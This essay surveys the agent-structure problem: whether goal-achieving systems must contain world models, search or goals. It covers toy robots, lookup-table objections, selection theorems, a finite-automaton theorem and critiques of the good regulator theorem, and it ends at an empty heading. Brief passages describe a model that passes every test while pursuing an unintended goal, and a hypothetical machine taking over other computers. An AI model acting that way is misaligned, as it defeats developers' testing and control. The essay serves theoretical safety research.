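# The agent-structure problem: does reliable goal-achieving behaviour require a world model, search or represented goals?

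## Behaviour, internal structure and the meanings of "world model"

The agent-structure problem is whether a system that reliably reaches its goals must have certain internal parts. The parts usually proposed are a model of the system's surroundings, a search through possible plans, and a representation of the goal. The name comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that looks for a mathematical account of what agents are, but engineers have argued over versions of the question since at least 1970.

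A robot can find its charger whether or not it keeps track of where it is. In 1949 W. Grey Walter designed and built a family of electro-mechanical "tortoises", whose history Holland traces in *The first biologically inspired robots*. One of them, Elsie, had a photocell and two valve amplifiers whose relays switched the steering and drive motors. Elsie turned away from strong light, and so moved around the lit hutch that held the charger without going in. By Walter's account, a low battery weakened the amplifiers, the avoidance stopped, and the tortoise drove into the hutch. No part of the circuit represented the hutch, and only the falling voltage reflected the need to recharge. According to its maker, iRobot, the Roomba Essential robot vacuum uses a straight wall as a reference point to work out its position, returns to the general area of its base, and then looks for an infrared signal,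 so something inside it does keep track of where it is.

Behaviour is what a system does for each input, and structure is how the computation that produces the behaviour is organised. The note *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of x + x and 2x, which have the same output for every input, yet one adds and the other multiplies. Quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted lists by different steps, and every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that implement it.

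Two neural networks can give exactly the same outputs and still differ in their internal causal organisation. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one network whose four units feed back into one another and a second that passes signals only forwards. Both give the same outputs with the same probabilities at a fixed delay, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording from one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. On one contested measure of how far a system's parts work as a whole, the first network scores 0.28 bits and the second scores zero. Training also produces this kind of variety. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks on one task, and all reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units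 in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### A world with two states

We can define the terms that the theorems share using a toy version of the charging robot. The robot is always in one of two *states*, the hall or the charger. At each time step it takes one of two *actions*, following the light or following the wall. The *transition function*, written P(s' | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'.

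| State now | Action | Charger next | Hall next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Follow the light | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hall | Follow the wall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Charger | Follow the light | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Charger | Follow the wall | 0.3 | 0.7 |

States, actions and a transition function together make a *controlled Markov process*. It includes no reward or goal location for the robot. Most of the theorems also assume that there are finitely many states, that the transition probabilities do not change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The hall meets all three conditions.

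Each row adds up to one, so four numbers (0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3) determine the whole process. A *world model* is an approximation of those numbers. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally as an estimate of the transition function with bounded error. For example, an estimate of 0.75 where the true value is 0.8 has an error of 0.05. An agent that represents only "I am in the hall" has a *state representation*, which is weaker because it leaves out what each action would do.

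A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. The simplest policies depend only on the current state and involve no chance, and there are exactly four of these in the hall. A policy may also depend on the whole history or choose actions at random with fixed odds. Some policies take a goal as a further input. A robot with such a policy follows the light when given the goal "charger" and the wall when given the goal "hall".

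*Regret* is the shortfall of an agent's performance against the best possible. Suppose a robot starts in the hall and its goal is to be at the charger one step later. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.8 and a wall-follower with probability 0.5, so the wall-follower's absolute regret is 0.3. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses proportional regret, 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's chance of success and V* the best available. The wall-follower's proportional regret is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375, and that of a robot that tosses a fair coin between the two actions is 0.1875. Richens and colleagues use the same measure but require it to stay below a limit for every goal in a large class, whereas Nayebi requires only a low average.

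Regret also depends heavily on the goal. If the robot only has to reach the charger *eventually*, every policy in this world succeeds with probability 1, so regret is zero for all of them and an observer learns nothing from a perfect record. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a slightly larger example, a line of five positions where each move can fail. Two quite different policies both reach the middle with certainty. A stricter goal, to touch either end and then return to the middle on the very next step, separates a policy that always goes left from one that always goes right, because success now depends on which kind of move is more likely to work.

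### Four ways to have a world model

"World model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictors of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and notes that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Even if the phrase refers only to the four numbers in the table, saying that the robot "has" a world model could mean that an outsider can recover the numbers from its choices, that its internal state carries them, that its mechanism uses them to choose, or that an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about the hall.

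The outsider can recover the probability by offering the robot bets. Suppose the robot must bet on ten attempts at following the light from the hall, choosing either that more than k of them will end at the charger or that at most k will. A competent robot takes "more" for every k up to 7 and "at most" from 8 upwards, so the outsider can infer that the probability of reaching the charger is somewhere near 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind works on any agent that is competent enough at enough goals, whatever its architecture, without access to its internals. Because the procedure uses only the agent's choices, it would return the same numbers for a lookup table that made those choices from a stored list of actions, with no further computation. Richens and colleagues therefore claim that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. Harwood,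 Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, likewise say that their result concerns the quantity of information in a policy and not its form. For the hall, their formula gives two bits, because learning which of the four simple policies is optimal for a given reward rules out three quarters of the environments that might have been the real one.

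Whether the robot's internal state carries the information is a separate question, which matters more when the robot cannot see everything. Suppose its eye fails for one step. If it last saw the hall and then followed the light, the chance that it is now at the charger is 0.8. If it last saw the charger and then followed the wall, the chance is 0.3. These probabilities are its *belief state*, the distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. A robot whose memory does not distinguish the two histories must make the same bet after both. Betting on the charger gives a proportional regret of 0.57 after the second history, and betting on the hall gives 0.75 after the first. Nayebi proves a general version: an agent with low average regret on such prediction tasks must have a memory that distinguishes histories whose futures differ by a wide enough margin.

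Researchers commonly test what a trained network's internal state carries with a *probe*, a simple function fitted to the network's activations to see whether it can read off some fact about the world. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) build a definition on this idea. In their example, a robot vacuum's network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan. The same kind of function must also be unable to read the position directly from the camera input, so that the result can be attributed to the network. The definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, so in the stricter vocabulary it describes a state representation.

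A system can also contain information that does not affect its behaviour, so an experimenter has to intervene to show that the information is used. A vacuum might log its position for an engineer's diagnostic screen while steering entirely by the infrared signal. A probe would read the position perfectly, but altering the log would not change the vacuum's path. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives this as one of several reasons why an accurate probe does not establish causal relevance; another is that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects, which it did with 100% accuracy on test images. They then copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the count changed. In the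 final layers, a probe could read the total count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but replacing their activations flipped the answer between one and two. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar result in a language model: removing internal features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own output changed the output far more often than removing an equal number that mattered to the probe alone.

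In the weakest sense, a system has a world model if an observer can consistently attribute beliefs about the environment to it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, assign to each internal state of an agent a set of environment states, and interpret the agent as believing that its environment is in one of them. The assignment is consistent if, after every action and sensor reading, the new set includes everything that a careful reasoner would still consider possible. They prove that any agent able to keep its world within acceptable bounds can be interpreted this way, which repairs the good regulator theorem of 1970. The interpretation depends partly on the observer and can be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so it can be interpreted as always believing that things are as they should be. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this,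 and doubt that anyone should take the doorstop's beliefs seriously.

For most pairs of these senses, a system can have a world model in one sense but not the other. A mechanism must carry a piece of information at the moment of choice to use it, but it can also carry information without using it, as the counting network did. Richens and colleagues concede that an agent might hold all four numbers exactly and still plan so badly that its choices reveal none of them. The theorems about agents with many goals show that a world model can be recovered from an agent's choices, while results about memory under hidden states show that the internal state carries predictive information. Evidence that a system uses a world model comes almost entirely from experiments on particular networks.

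### Model, search and goal

Even a world model that a system uses would be only one part of an agent. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes three parts: a world model that improves as observations come in, a planning module that identifies candidate actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of the agent's values that picks the preferred outcome. In the hall, the model is the four numbers, planning is comparing 0.8 with 0.5, and the value is some internal marker for "charger". The post also gives an example of success without any of these parts. In a maze without loops, staying against the left wall always leads to the end.

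Each part can exist without the others. A simulator of the hall contains all four numbers but has no goal. A thermostat's dial represents a goal, but the thermostat doesn't search through plans. A robot with the two hall probabilities swapped will compare its options correctly and then follow the wall, so search is not evidence of an accurate model. A model doesn't imply search at the time of action either. Zhu points out that knowledge of the world can support planning in the moment, supply simulated practice during training, or feed directly into a learned reflex. A robot could practise in a simulated hall a million times and be deployed with only the rule "follow the light".

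There is a further obstacle to inferring goals. Richens and colleagues compare three calculations, each of which derives a policy, a model or a goal from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their theorem derives a model from a policy and a goal. A robot that follows the light from the hall may want the charger and have accurate probabilities, or it may equally want to stay in the hall and wrongly believe that the light leads to the charger only 20% of the time. One choice cannot distinguish these cases. Because the theorem takes the goal as given, it is no evidence that the agent represents a goal internally.

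### Why the inside matters

People who study AI care about structure because tests cover only a small part of what a system will meet. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and that arguments over world models are often about whether good performance will carry over to cases outside the test set. Harwood and colleagues give the fragility of machine learning systems in unfamiliar conditions as a reason for their work, and hope that performance alone might one day show when to trust a system. The concern is greater when the structure itself might be dangerous. One model might behave well in every test because it follows harmless habits, and another because it is searching for the best way to reach a goal its developers never intended. Their test results could be identical, and they could still behave differently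 on the first unusual input. Many arguments about dangerous AI start with a description of such a structure, followed by informal reasoning about how likely training is to produce it. The LessWrong post is an attempt to make that reasoning formal.

*Behavior versus structure* goes further, claiming that agent-like structure guarantees agent-like behaviour in general, whereas a good record on some inputs does not. This is too strong if agent-like behaviour means success. If someone moved the charger to another room and left a reading lamp on in the hall, a tortoise with a low battery would drive to the lamp. The Roomba would presumably return to where its base used to be and look for a signal that is no longer there. Both robots would fail despite perfect records until then, but anyone who knew how each was built could have predicted where it would go.

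## The agent-structure conjecture and the lookup-table objection

In a 2019 post, Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations researcher, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant admitted that the question was not well specified, and wanted definitions that would make the answer yes in a useful way. Defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the answer trivially yes. Garrabrant tentatively described the architecture as the familiar combination of a world model, a goal and search. *Agent structure problem*, by the research group Dovetail, calls the implication a "pre-formal conjecture" and claims only that a system with agent-like behaviour "probably" has agent-like structure.

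The obvious counterexample is a lookup table. For any agent, one could list what it would do after every possible sequence of observations. A machine that only finds the matching row and does what it lists would behave just as the agent does, with no model, search or goal inside it.

### The size of the table

The robot in the two-state world sees one of two things at each step, the hall or the charger. After 20 steps there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible histories, and a phone could store an action for each. If the robot's sensor instead gave 10 bits per step, enough for 1,024 readings, there would be 2^200 possible histories after 20 steps, about 1.6 × 10^60. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so a table that used one atom per row would need more than ten billion Earths. Even at one bit per row, the table would take 134 megabytes for the third step and 137 gigabytes for the fourth.

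A table can save space by giving common entries shorter codes than rare ones. According to one of the posts summarised in Dovetail's *Our Writings*, a table with m entries, counting inputs and outputs together, occupies at least Σ n_i log₂(m/n_i) bits, where n_i is the number of times entry i appears. Suppose a black box holds a program of a million bits and seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. A table of 63,000 different entries needs about 16 bits for each, or about a million bits in total. So once the box has answered about 31,500 different inputs correctly, each with its own output, it cannot be using a table.

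This result is modest because it requires knowing the program's length, which is a fact about the inside of the box. It also doesn't prove that the box computes the intended function, since another function might agree on every input tested so far. And many programs are part table. For example, a program can square the last digit of a number by computing the digit and then looking up its square in a list of ten. This program captures something about the function that a full table would miss, even though it contains a table.

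Roboticists had a version of this dispute in the 1980s, when some proposed "universal plans", in which an agent looks up its current situation in a table or circuit and acts at once. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg replied by comparing the number of possible plans with the number of circuits of a given size. With *n* yes-or-no sensors and *a* possible actions, there are (2^a)^(2^n) plans, but at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits of *g* gates, where a gate has two inputs and one output. With one action, a typical plan therefore needs about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to do some of its thinking at run time. He gave the example of stacking blocks while a baby keeps knocking them about. The best response, such as carrying two blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, would depend on a great many details.

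But the count covers every circuit, including a computer that runs a planning program, so most possible plans are also too complicated for a planner of reasonable size. Ginsberg saw this and relied on the intuition that people solve planning problems by figuring out what to do, and that a machine could copy their methods if the environment is predictable enough. So the size argument favours a program over a table only when the behaviour has some regularity that a short program can exploit.

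### Where the table came from

Garrabrant's own reply is that perhaps the only way to get such a table is to use something agent-like to find it, since nobody would fill in 10^60 sensible rows by luck. This reply doesn't depend on the table being too big to build. Garrabrant therefore widened the claim. If a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to your attention.

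The words about attention address a program that prints every possible table in turn. With two actions there are 2^(2^200) tables, and a few lines of code would eventually print them all, including the excellent one. But picking out the excellent one means supplying 2^200 bits, one for each row, which is all the information in the table.

The discussion under Garrabrant's post turned to the Sphex wasp, which responds to the same stimulus the same way every time. The wasp doesn't search, but it evolved through selection among a great many wasps, so one could treat the whole lineage as the agent, with survival as its goal. Widening the claim this way makes it easier to prove but much less useful. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeated small corrections, is itself a search, so every network trained this way satisfies the wider claim, whatever is inside it. Knowing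 that the training procedure searched doesn't tell developers whether the network itself will look for unwelcome routes to a goal.

A correct table is also unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose a coin toss fills in each row with one of two actions, only one of which is right. The chance that the table gets through one particular 20-step run is 2^−20, about one in a million, and the chance that it is right in every row is 2^−(2^200). The chance that 1,000 random bits match one particular program of that length is 2^−1000, which is tiny but far larger. So among systems that behave well, short programs should vastly outnumber tables, although this alone doesn't show that the short programs are agents.

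Arguments from probability also need a stated distribution over systems, and the result depends on which one we choose. One commenter imagined a computer that waits 24 hours and then takes over other machines using a flaw that its owner discovered. The computer has no world model, yet from the outside it seems to be doing the steering. The reply was that hardly any initial states of a computer include such a script, so an explanation has to bring in the owner, who does have a world model. But the same argument can count against the owner, because hardly any arrangements of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen include a computer programmer, and the script is much simpler than a person.

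### Wentworth's version

In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme for the question. He called for "selection theorems", results of the form "whatever passes this performance test has this property". The test need not be biological. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples of a researcher who scraps some agent designs and keeps others, and of a market that bankrupts bad traders. The standard examples of selection theorems are the coherence theorems, which show, roughly, that an agent whose choices don't fit the pattern of maximising expected utility does worse than some other available strategy. These theorems don't describe the selection itself, so we still have to assume that the better strategy wins. Nayebi has since taken up the programme by name.

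In a review posted in the comments on Wentworth's post, the user DragonGod praises the programme but doubts its focus on agents. The coherence theorems assume that preferences are complete, never change and don't depend on how the agent arrived at its situation, which describes people and financial markets poorly. A language model trained only to predict text may not be an agent in the required sense either, in which case theorems about agents would not apply to it.

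In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered a prize for an especially ambitious selection theorem, and Wentworth wrote a post to explain what would count as a solution. The theorem would show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, it very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system gets larger or steers harder. Wentworth added "robustly" after a comment. The word rules out cases like a virus that steers a whole population into coughing but doesn't evolve, because the steering stops once people develop immunity or a vaccine.

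Wentworth wants a theorem about a system's internal parts. The search process must be a subsystem that takes in a problem and returns a plan, and has no other informative contact with the rest of the system. The world model must be a similarly separate store of information about the world, though Wentworth is less sure what should pass in and out of it. Wentworth allows occasional random interference, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. Results that only show that a system behaves *as if* it had these parts do not count, and Wentworth includes the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem among them. The setting must also be rich enough to describe everyday life, which excludes environments with no hidden state. By these standards, the proof that an outsider can recover transition probabilities from a competent agent's choices would not qualify, because it assumes that the agent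 sees the whole state and because it establishes nothing about the agent's internal structure.

The standard for disproof is higher still, because a proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof must work in all of them. Wentworth expected people to cite Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. That wouldn't count, because real agents and environments aren't arbitrary programs. His model of a good disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, whose argument applies to any sufficiently expressive system of arithmetic. This standard is reasonable for judging a prize, but it makes the claim very hard to refute. Wentworth said that if he were shown a physical counterexample, he might well decide that the problem statement had left something out.

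### A filter on policies

In early 2024 Alex Altair led a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, that tried to state the problem mathematically. The team modelled the policy and its environment as two machines that pass symbols back and forth. At each step the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and emits an action, and the environment receives the action, updates its own memory and emits an observation. Altair takes a class of environments and a class of policies, runs every policy in every environment for t steps, and gives each policy one performance score. He then discards every policy that scores more than δ below the ideal.

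Suppose the charging robot could be in either of two worlds, the original one or a mirror world in which following the light and following the wall have swapped probabilities. Someone carries the robot back to the hall after each attempt. A robot that always follows the light reaches the charger in 65% of attempts, averaged over the two worlds. A robot that keeps its method after a success and switches after a failure needs only one bit of memory and reaches the charger in about 71%. A robot that tries both methods often enough to compare them, keeps a tally for each, and then settles on the better one approaches the maximum of 80%. If δ is 0.1, both the switching robot and the tallying robot qualify. If δ is 0.05, only the tallying robot does, and its tallies are rough estimates of two of the transition probabilities.

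A lookup table could copy the tallying robot and survive too, so Altair adds another filter that removes every policy whose description is longer than n bits. The limit has to be at least as long as the description of some genuine agent, or the filter may remove every policy. Altair also suggests enlarging the class of environments until no finite table has enough rows to cover it.

The remaining policies should look like agents. Altair writes struct(π) for the degree of agent structure in a policy π, with 1 for an ideal agent and presumably 0 for a lookup table. The theorem would provide a function ε such that every surviving policy satisfies

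struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n),

where ε shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer and the permitted shortfall gets smaller. If someone reported the size of a model, how long it ran and how well it performed, we could calculate the least agent structure it must contain. A constant ε of 1 would make the inequality true and useless.

Altair doesn't specify the class of environments, the class of policies or the performance score, and leaves struct undefined, though the whole question depends on it. In the two-world example, a single number recording which world looks more likely would serve the robot as well as two tallies, but we can't judge how agent-like that is without a definition of struct. Altair says the statement isn't yet a conjecture, because it has no truth value until someone defines these terms. The team proved no theorem, and Altair allows that some policies may approach perfect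 performance with no agent structure.

Dovetail would welcome that outcome too. One of the bets in its *Our research agenda* is that a system's safety depends largely on general features of its architecture, such as how close it is to an ideal agent. Dovetail reasons that if systems can perform reliably across many environments without agent structure, they are less dangerous, and developers could build them with more confidence. This may be true of the danger that a system will find its own route to a bad goal, but a system with no agent structure can still do a lot of harm, as the coughing virus shows.

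### Why a short, fast program might search

Ruling out a lookup table doesn't establish that a program searches. The usual argument for search relies on limits to both memory and time. A short program can't store an answer for every situation, so it has to work answers out. If it also has to be quick, it can't try every possibility. A robot with ten actions has 10^20 possible sequences of 20 actions, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 3,000 years. A program that is both short and fast needs a method that works on many problems and ignores most of the candidates.

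johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argues that such methods exist and that training should find them. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it. When the route-finding algorithm A* looks for a road from Los Angeles to Seattle, it doesn't list complete routes. It finds routes to places in between and uses straight-line distance to decide which to extend. The distance is the answer to an easier problem, in which the roads don't matter, and the same trick of dropping constraints produces useful guides for many other problems. Since the trip to Sacramento is a problem of the same type as the trip to Seattle, one compact routine can handle both. Wentworth then argues that training favours compact solutions. The fewer parameters a policy needs, the more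 of the others are free to vary, and so the larger the share of possible networks that implement it.

Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that the usual training penalty on large weights favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. Vendrov argued that if networks were compact programs surrounded by spare parameters, engineers could shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed about two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two is already a lot of spare room, and that small weights and short descriptions may be nearly equivalent. Vendrov still became much more inclined to expect algorithms like A* inside trained networks, mainly because of the general trick for producing guides. Thane Ruthenis added that real environments keep presenting agents with situations they could not have memorised,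 and that agents that fail sometimes die.

Even if training favours short, fast programs, some of these programs don't search. For example, a program can follow the left wall of a maze without comparing routes. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that Wentworth's definition of search seems to include matrix inversion, which solves a whole family of curve-fitting problems without comparing any candidate solutions. *Searching for Search* concedes that researchers have clear examples of search but don't know what the general category is.

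A proof would also have to show that no other type of program does as well within the same limits. DragonGod's review uses sorting to illustrate such a proof. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a yes-or-no comparison can at best halve the number remaining, so any method that sorts by comparing pairs needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. The proof covers every such method, including methods nobody has invented yet, because "sorts by comparing pairs" is a precise condition. Nobody has an equivalent condition for agents, and DragonGod notes that bounds this tight are rare even in computer science.

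The theorem would probably have to account for how much computation an agent uses. One commenter on Wentworth's problem described an agent that starts with some plan and repeatedly adjusts it against freshly sampled world models, without ever storing a best model. Given enough time, it reaches the same plan as an agent that builds its model first and then plans, but it generally needs more computation. If the construction works, good plans alone don't guarantee that an agent has separate parts for modelling and planning. The way to get good plans with the least computation might still keep the two separate.

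### A theorem about finite machines

In early 2026 Winter Cross, a mathematician and fellow at Dovetail, proved a small theorem of the kind Altair's team had wanted. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* assumes that every policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The input encodes the history, the starting state and the goal, and the state in which the machine stops determines the action. A lookup-table policy has a finite list of rows and one default action for everything else.

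Cross tests the policies in a sequence of ever larger environments, each with more goals. A policy's performance is its total chance of success, summed over every goal and starting state, and its robustness is how fast this total grows. Suppose the kth environment has k² combinations of goal and starting state, and a policy that always takes the same action succeeds in k of them. A table with 1,000 rows that uses this action as its default can succeed in at most k + 1,000. A policy that succeeds in half of the combinations does better than this from k = 46 onward, and its lead keeps growing. In general, a table can't be more robust than its default action, so a policy that is more robust than every single-action policy isn't a table.

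The proof then shows that the machine's diagram contains at least two distinct loops. Since the policy isn't a table, at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. A machine with a fixed number of states can accept infinitely many inputs only if it can revisit a state while reading one, which requires a loop. Each of the two actions needs its own loop. The result also holds for automata with a simple stack memory.

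The theorem doesn't require knowing the program's length, because the growing environments eventually become too large for any table. But it shows little about agents. A machine that takes one action if its input ends in 0 and another if it ends in 1 has the required loops, and Cross acknowledges that this is far from agent structure. Robustness compares rates of growth, so a policy that succeeds nine times as often as the best single action doesn't meet the theorem's condition if its rate of growth is the same.

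Related work at Dovetail takes other approaches to the problem. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* also models agents as finite-state machines that turn a history of observations into actions. Cross has since written on probabilities under a simplicity prior, a distribution that favours simpler explanations. An argument that lookup tables are improbable requires something like this. For the theorem itself, Cross proposes moving from finite-state machines to Turing machines, the standard model of a general computer, and adding assumptions about the environment until robustness requires something that works like a world model, a search or a representation of values.

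## The good regulator theorem, its critics and its repairs

The best-known argument that control requires a model is much older than the agent-structure conjecture. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), the engineer Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proved a theorem about regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep some outcome under control. They wrote that designers had treated making a model as optional, and that the theorem showed it to be compulsory. They also concluded that the brain must model its environment if it is to regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently. The proof takes about a page and is basically sound, but the result is much weaker than the title suggests.

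### Regulators, outcomes and entropy

The theorem concerns a system's state S, a regulator's action R and the resulting outcome Z. In one of the paper's examples, an airport, S covers the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, R covers events in the control tower, and Z covers everything that might happen at the airport, good or bad. The outcome is a deterministic function of action and state, Z = ψ(R, S), and the states occur with fixed probabilities. The proof describes a regulator by P(R | S), the probability that it takes each action in each state.

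Conant and Ashby considered three ways to measure success. A regulator might succeed if the outcome falls within a set of good outcomes, if it stays numerically close to a target, or if its *entropy* is low. They chose entropy because it also works when outcomes fall into categories, such as the species of fish that a trawler catches. The entropy of Z, in bits, is

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z)),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. An outcome that never varies has an entropy of zero, and four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. An *optimal* regulator, in this theorem, is one that makes H(Z) as small as possible. It makes the outcome predictable, whether or not anyone would want that outcome.

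### A system that the regulator must track

Suppose S is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the regulator chooses an action R from the same four numbers. The outcome is S + R, except that counting starts again at 0 after 3, so 3 + 1 gives 0.

| Action | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| R = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| R = 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| R = 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

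A regulator that always takes the same action leaves all four outcomes equally likely, so H(Z) is 2 bits. A regulator that responds to states 0, 1, 2 and 3 with actions 0, 3, 2 and 1 holds Z at 0, so H(Z) is zero. Three other regulators do equally well by holding Z at 1, 2 or 3. Each of the four takes a different action in every state, so an optimal regulator of this system must track S, and anyone who knows which of the four it is can work out S from the action alone.

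### The proof

The same table shows why randomness makes a regulator worse. If the regulator that holds Z at 0 instead tosses a fair coin between actions 0 and 1 in state 0, Z is 0 with probability 7/8 and 1 with probability 1/8, which gives an entropy of 0.54 bits. Weighting the coin to choose action 0 three times in four changes the probabilities to 15/16 and 1/16 and lowers the entropy to 0.34 bits. If the regulator always takes action 0 in state 0, the entropy is zero again.

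In general, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂. Entropy falls as the probabilities of the two outcomes move apart, so we can lower it by shifting a little probability from one action to the other in the direction that widens the gap. But then the regulator wasn't optimal. So all the actions an optimal regulator ever takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this lemma the heart of the proof.

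An optimal regulator may still alternate between actions that have the same effect. Suppose we add an action 4 to the table that does exactly what action 0 does. A regulator that holds Z at 0 could toss a coin between 0 and 4 whenever S is 0, and H(Z) would still be zero. We can remove this randomness without affecting the outcome by keeping only one of the equivalent actions for each state. The regulator then takes exactly one action in each state, so there is a mapping *h* from states to actions, R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and their theorem establishes only that *h* exists. A regulator is a "model" of the system in the sense that its action is a function of the system's state.

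### A model that is a constant

A function can give the same value for every input. Suppose S is the pressure in a pipe, again 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, R is how far a valve is open, and the flow Z is S × R.

| Action | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 (closed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| R = 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| R = 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A valve that is always closed gives a flow of 0 at every pressure, so H(Z) is zero and the regulator is optimal. Its action is also a function of S, the constant function h(S) = 0. It therefore meets the theorem's conditions and counts as a model of the pressure, although it needs no pressure gauge and an observer can't learn anything about the pressure from its position. The simplicity requirement doesn't exclude this valve, because it only penalises randomness. A valve that opens fully at pressure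 0 and closes at every other pressure is just as simple by this standard.

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Imran Thobani describes a golfer on a green that slopes so that every putt rolls into the hole. The simplest regulator always holds the putter at the same arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees, and this angle is a function of the hole's position only because it is constant. In Thobani's view, a real model must make predictions that represent something in the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

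Some later theorems rule out such cases by assumption. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that must cope with changes in their environment, and assumes that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. The valve fails this condition if the aim is to stop the flow, because keeping it closed is best however likely each pressure is.

### The title and the theorem

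The coin-tossing regulator shows that the word "every" in the title is too strong. Conant and Ashby concede after the proof that some optimal regulators are not models, but say that all of these are "unnecessarily complex". Thobani points out that this isn't necessarily what an engineer means by complexity, since a regulator with no noise could take more work to build than one with some. Virgo and colleagues also note that the proof covers only some good regulators, and credit earlier blog posts by John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) with the same observation. Baez, a mathematician, got stuck on the paper because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and doesn't state its hypotheses clearly, so he wrote out a guess at what the theorem was meant to be.

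The abstract makes a stronger claim than the title, that the simplest optimal regulator must be *isomorphic* with the system. An isomorphism normally pairs the parts of two things one to one. The four regulators in the first table pair each state with its own action, but the closed valve assigns one action to all four states. Conant and Ashby knew that the word was hard to define. They work through examples including a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a subway map and more abstract cases, and find no natural boundary between models and other things. They remark that one could seemingly make almost any assertion true by adjusting the definitions. The definition they settle on allows many states to share an action.

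Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), said the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen". Making a model ordinarily means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them. In the proof, the regulator's behaviour depends directly on S, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A device that receives S and passes it on unchanged would count as a model. Wentworth also objects that the paper first poses a harder problem, in which the regulator receives information about the disturbances that affect S, and then solves the easier one without pointing out the difference.

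These details matter because other researchers have relied on the title. Thobani lists several examples. Seligman and three co-authors cited the theorem in 2013 as proof that the brain needs internal models, meaning representations that can simulate possible futures. A 2020 paper of advice for new robotics students cited it as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects an argument that uses the theorem to support machine consciousness, but accepts that regulation requires an internal model. The claim that a regulator must *be* a model has here become the claim that it must *contain* one, but the proof doesn't refer to anything inside the regulator. Li and colleagues, more cautiously, think the theorem's premises are unlikely to hold in real settings and find it of little immediate use for neural networks, although they consider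 its treatment of models as isomorphisms an important reference point for their own definition.

### Whether low entropy is success

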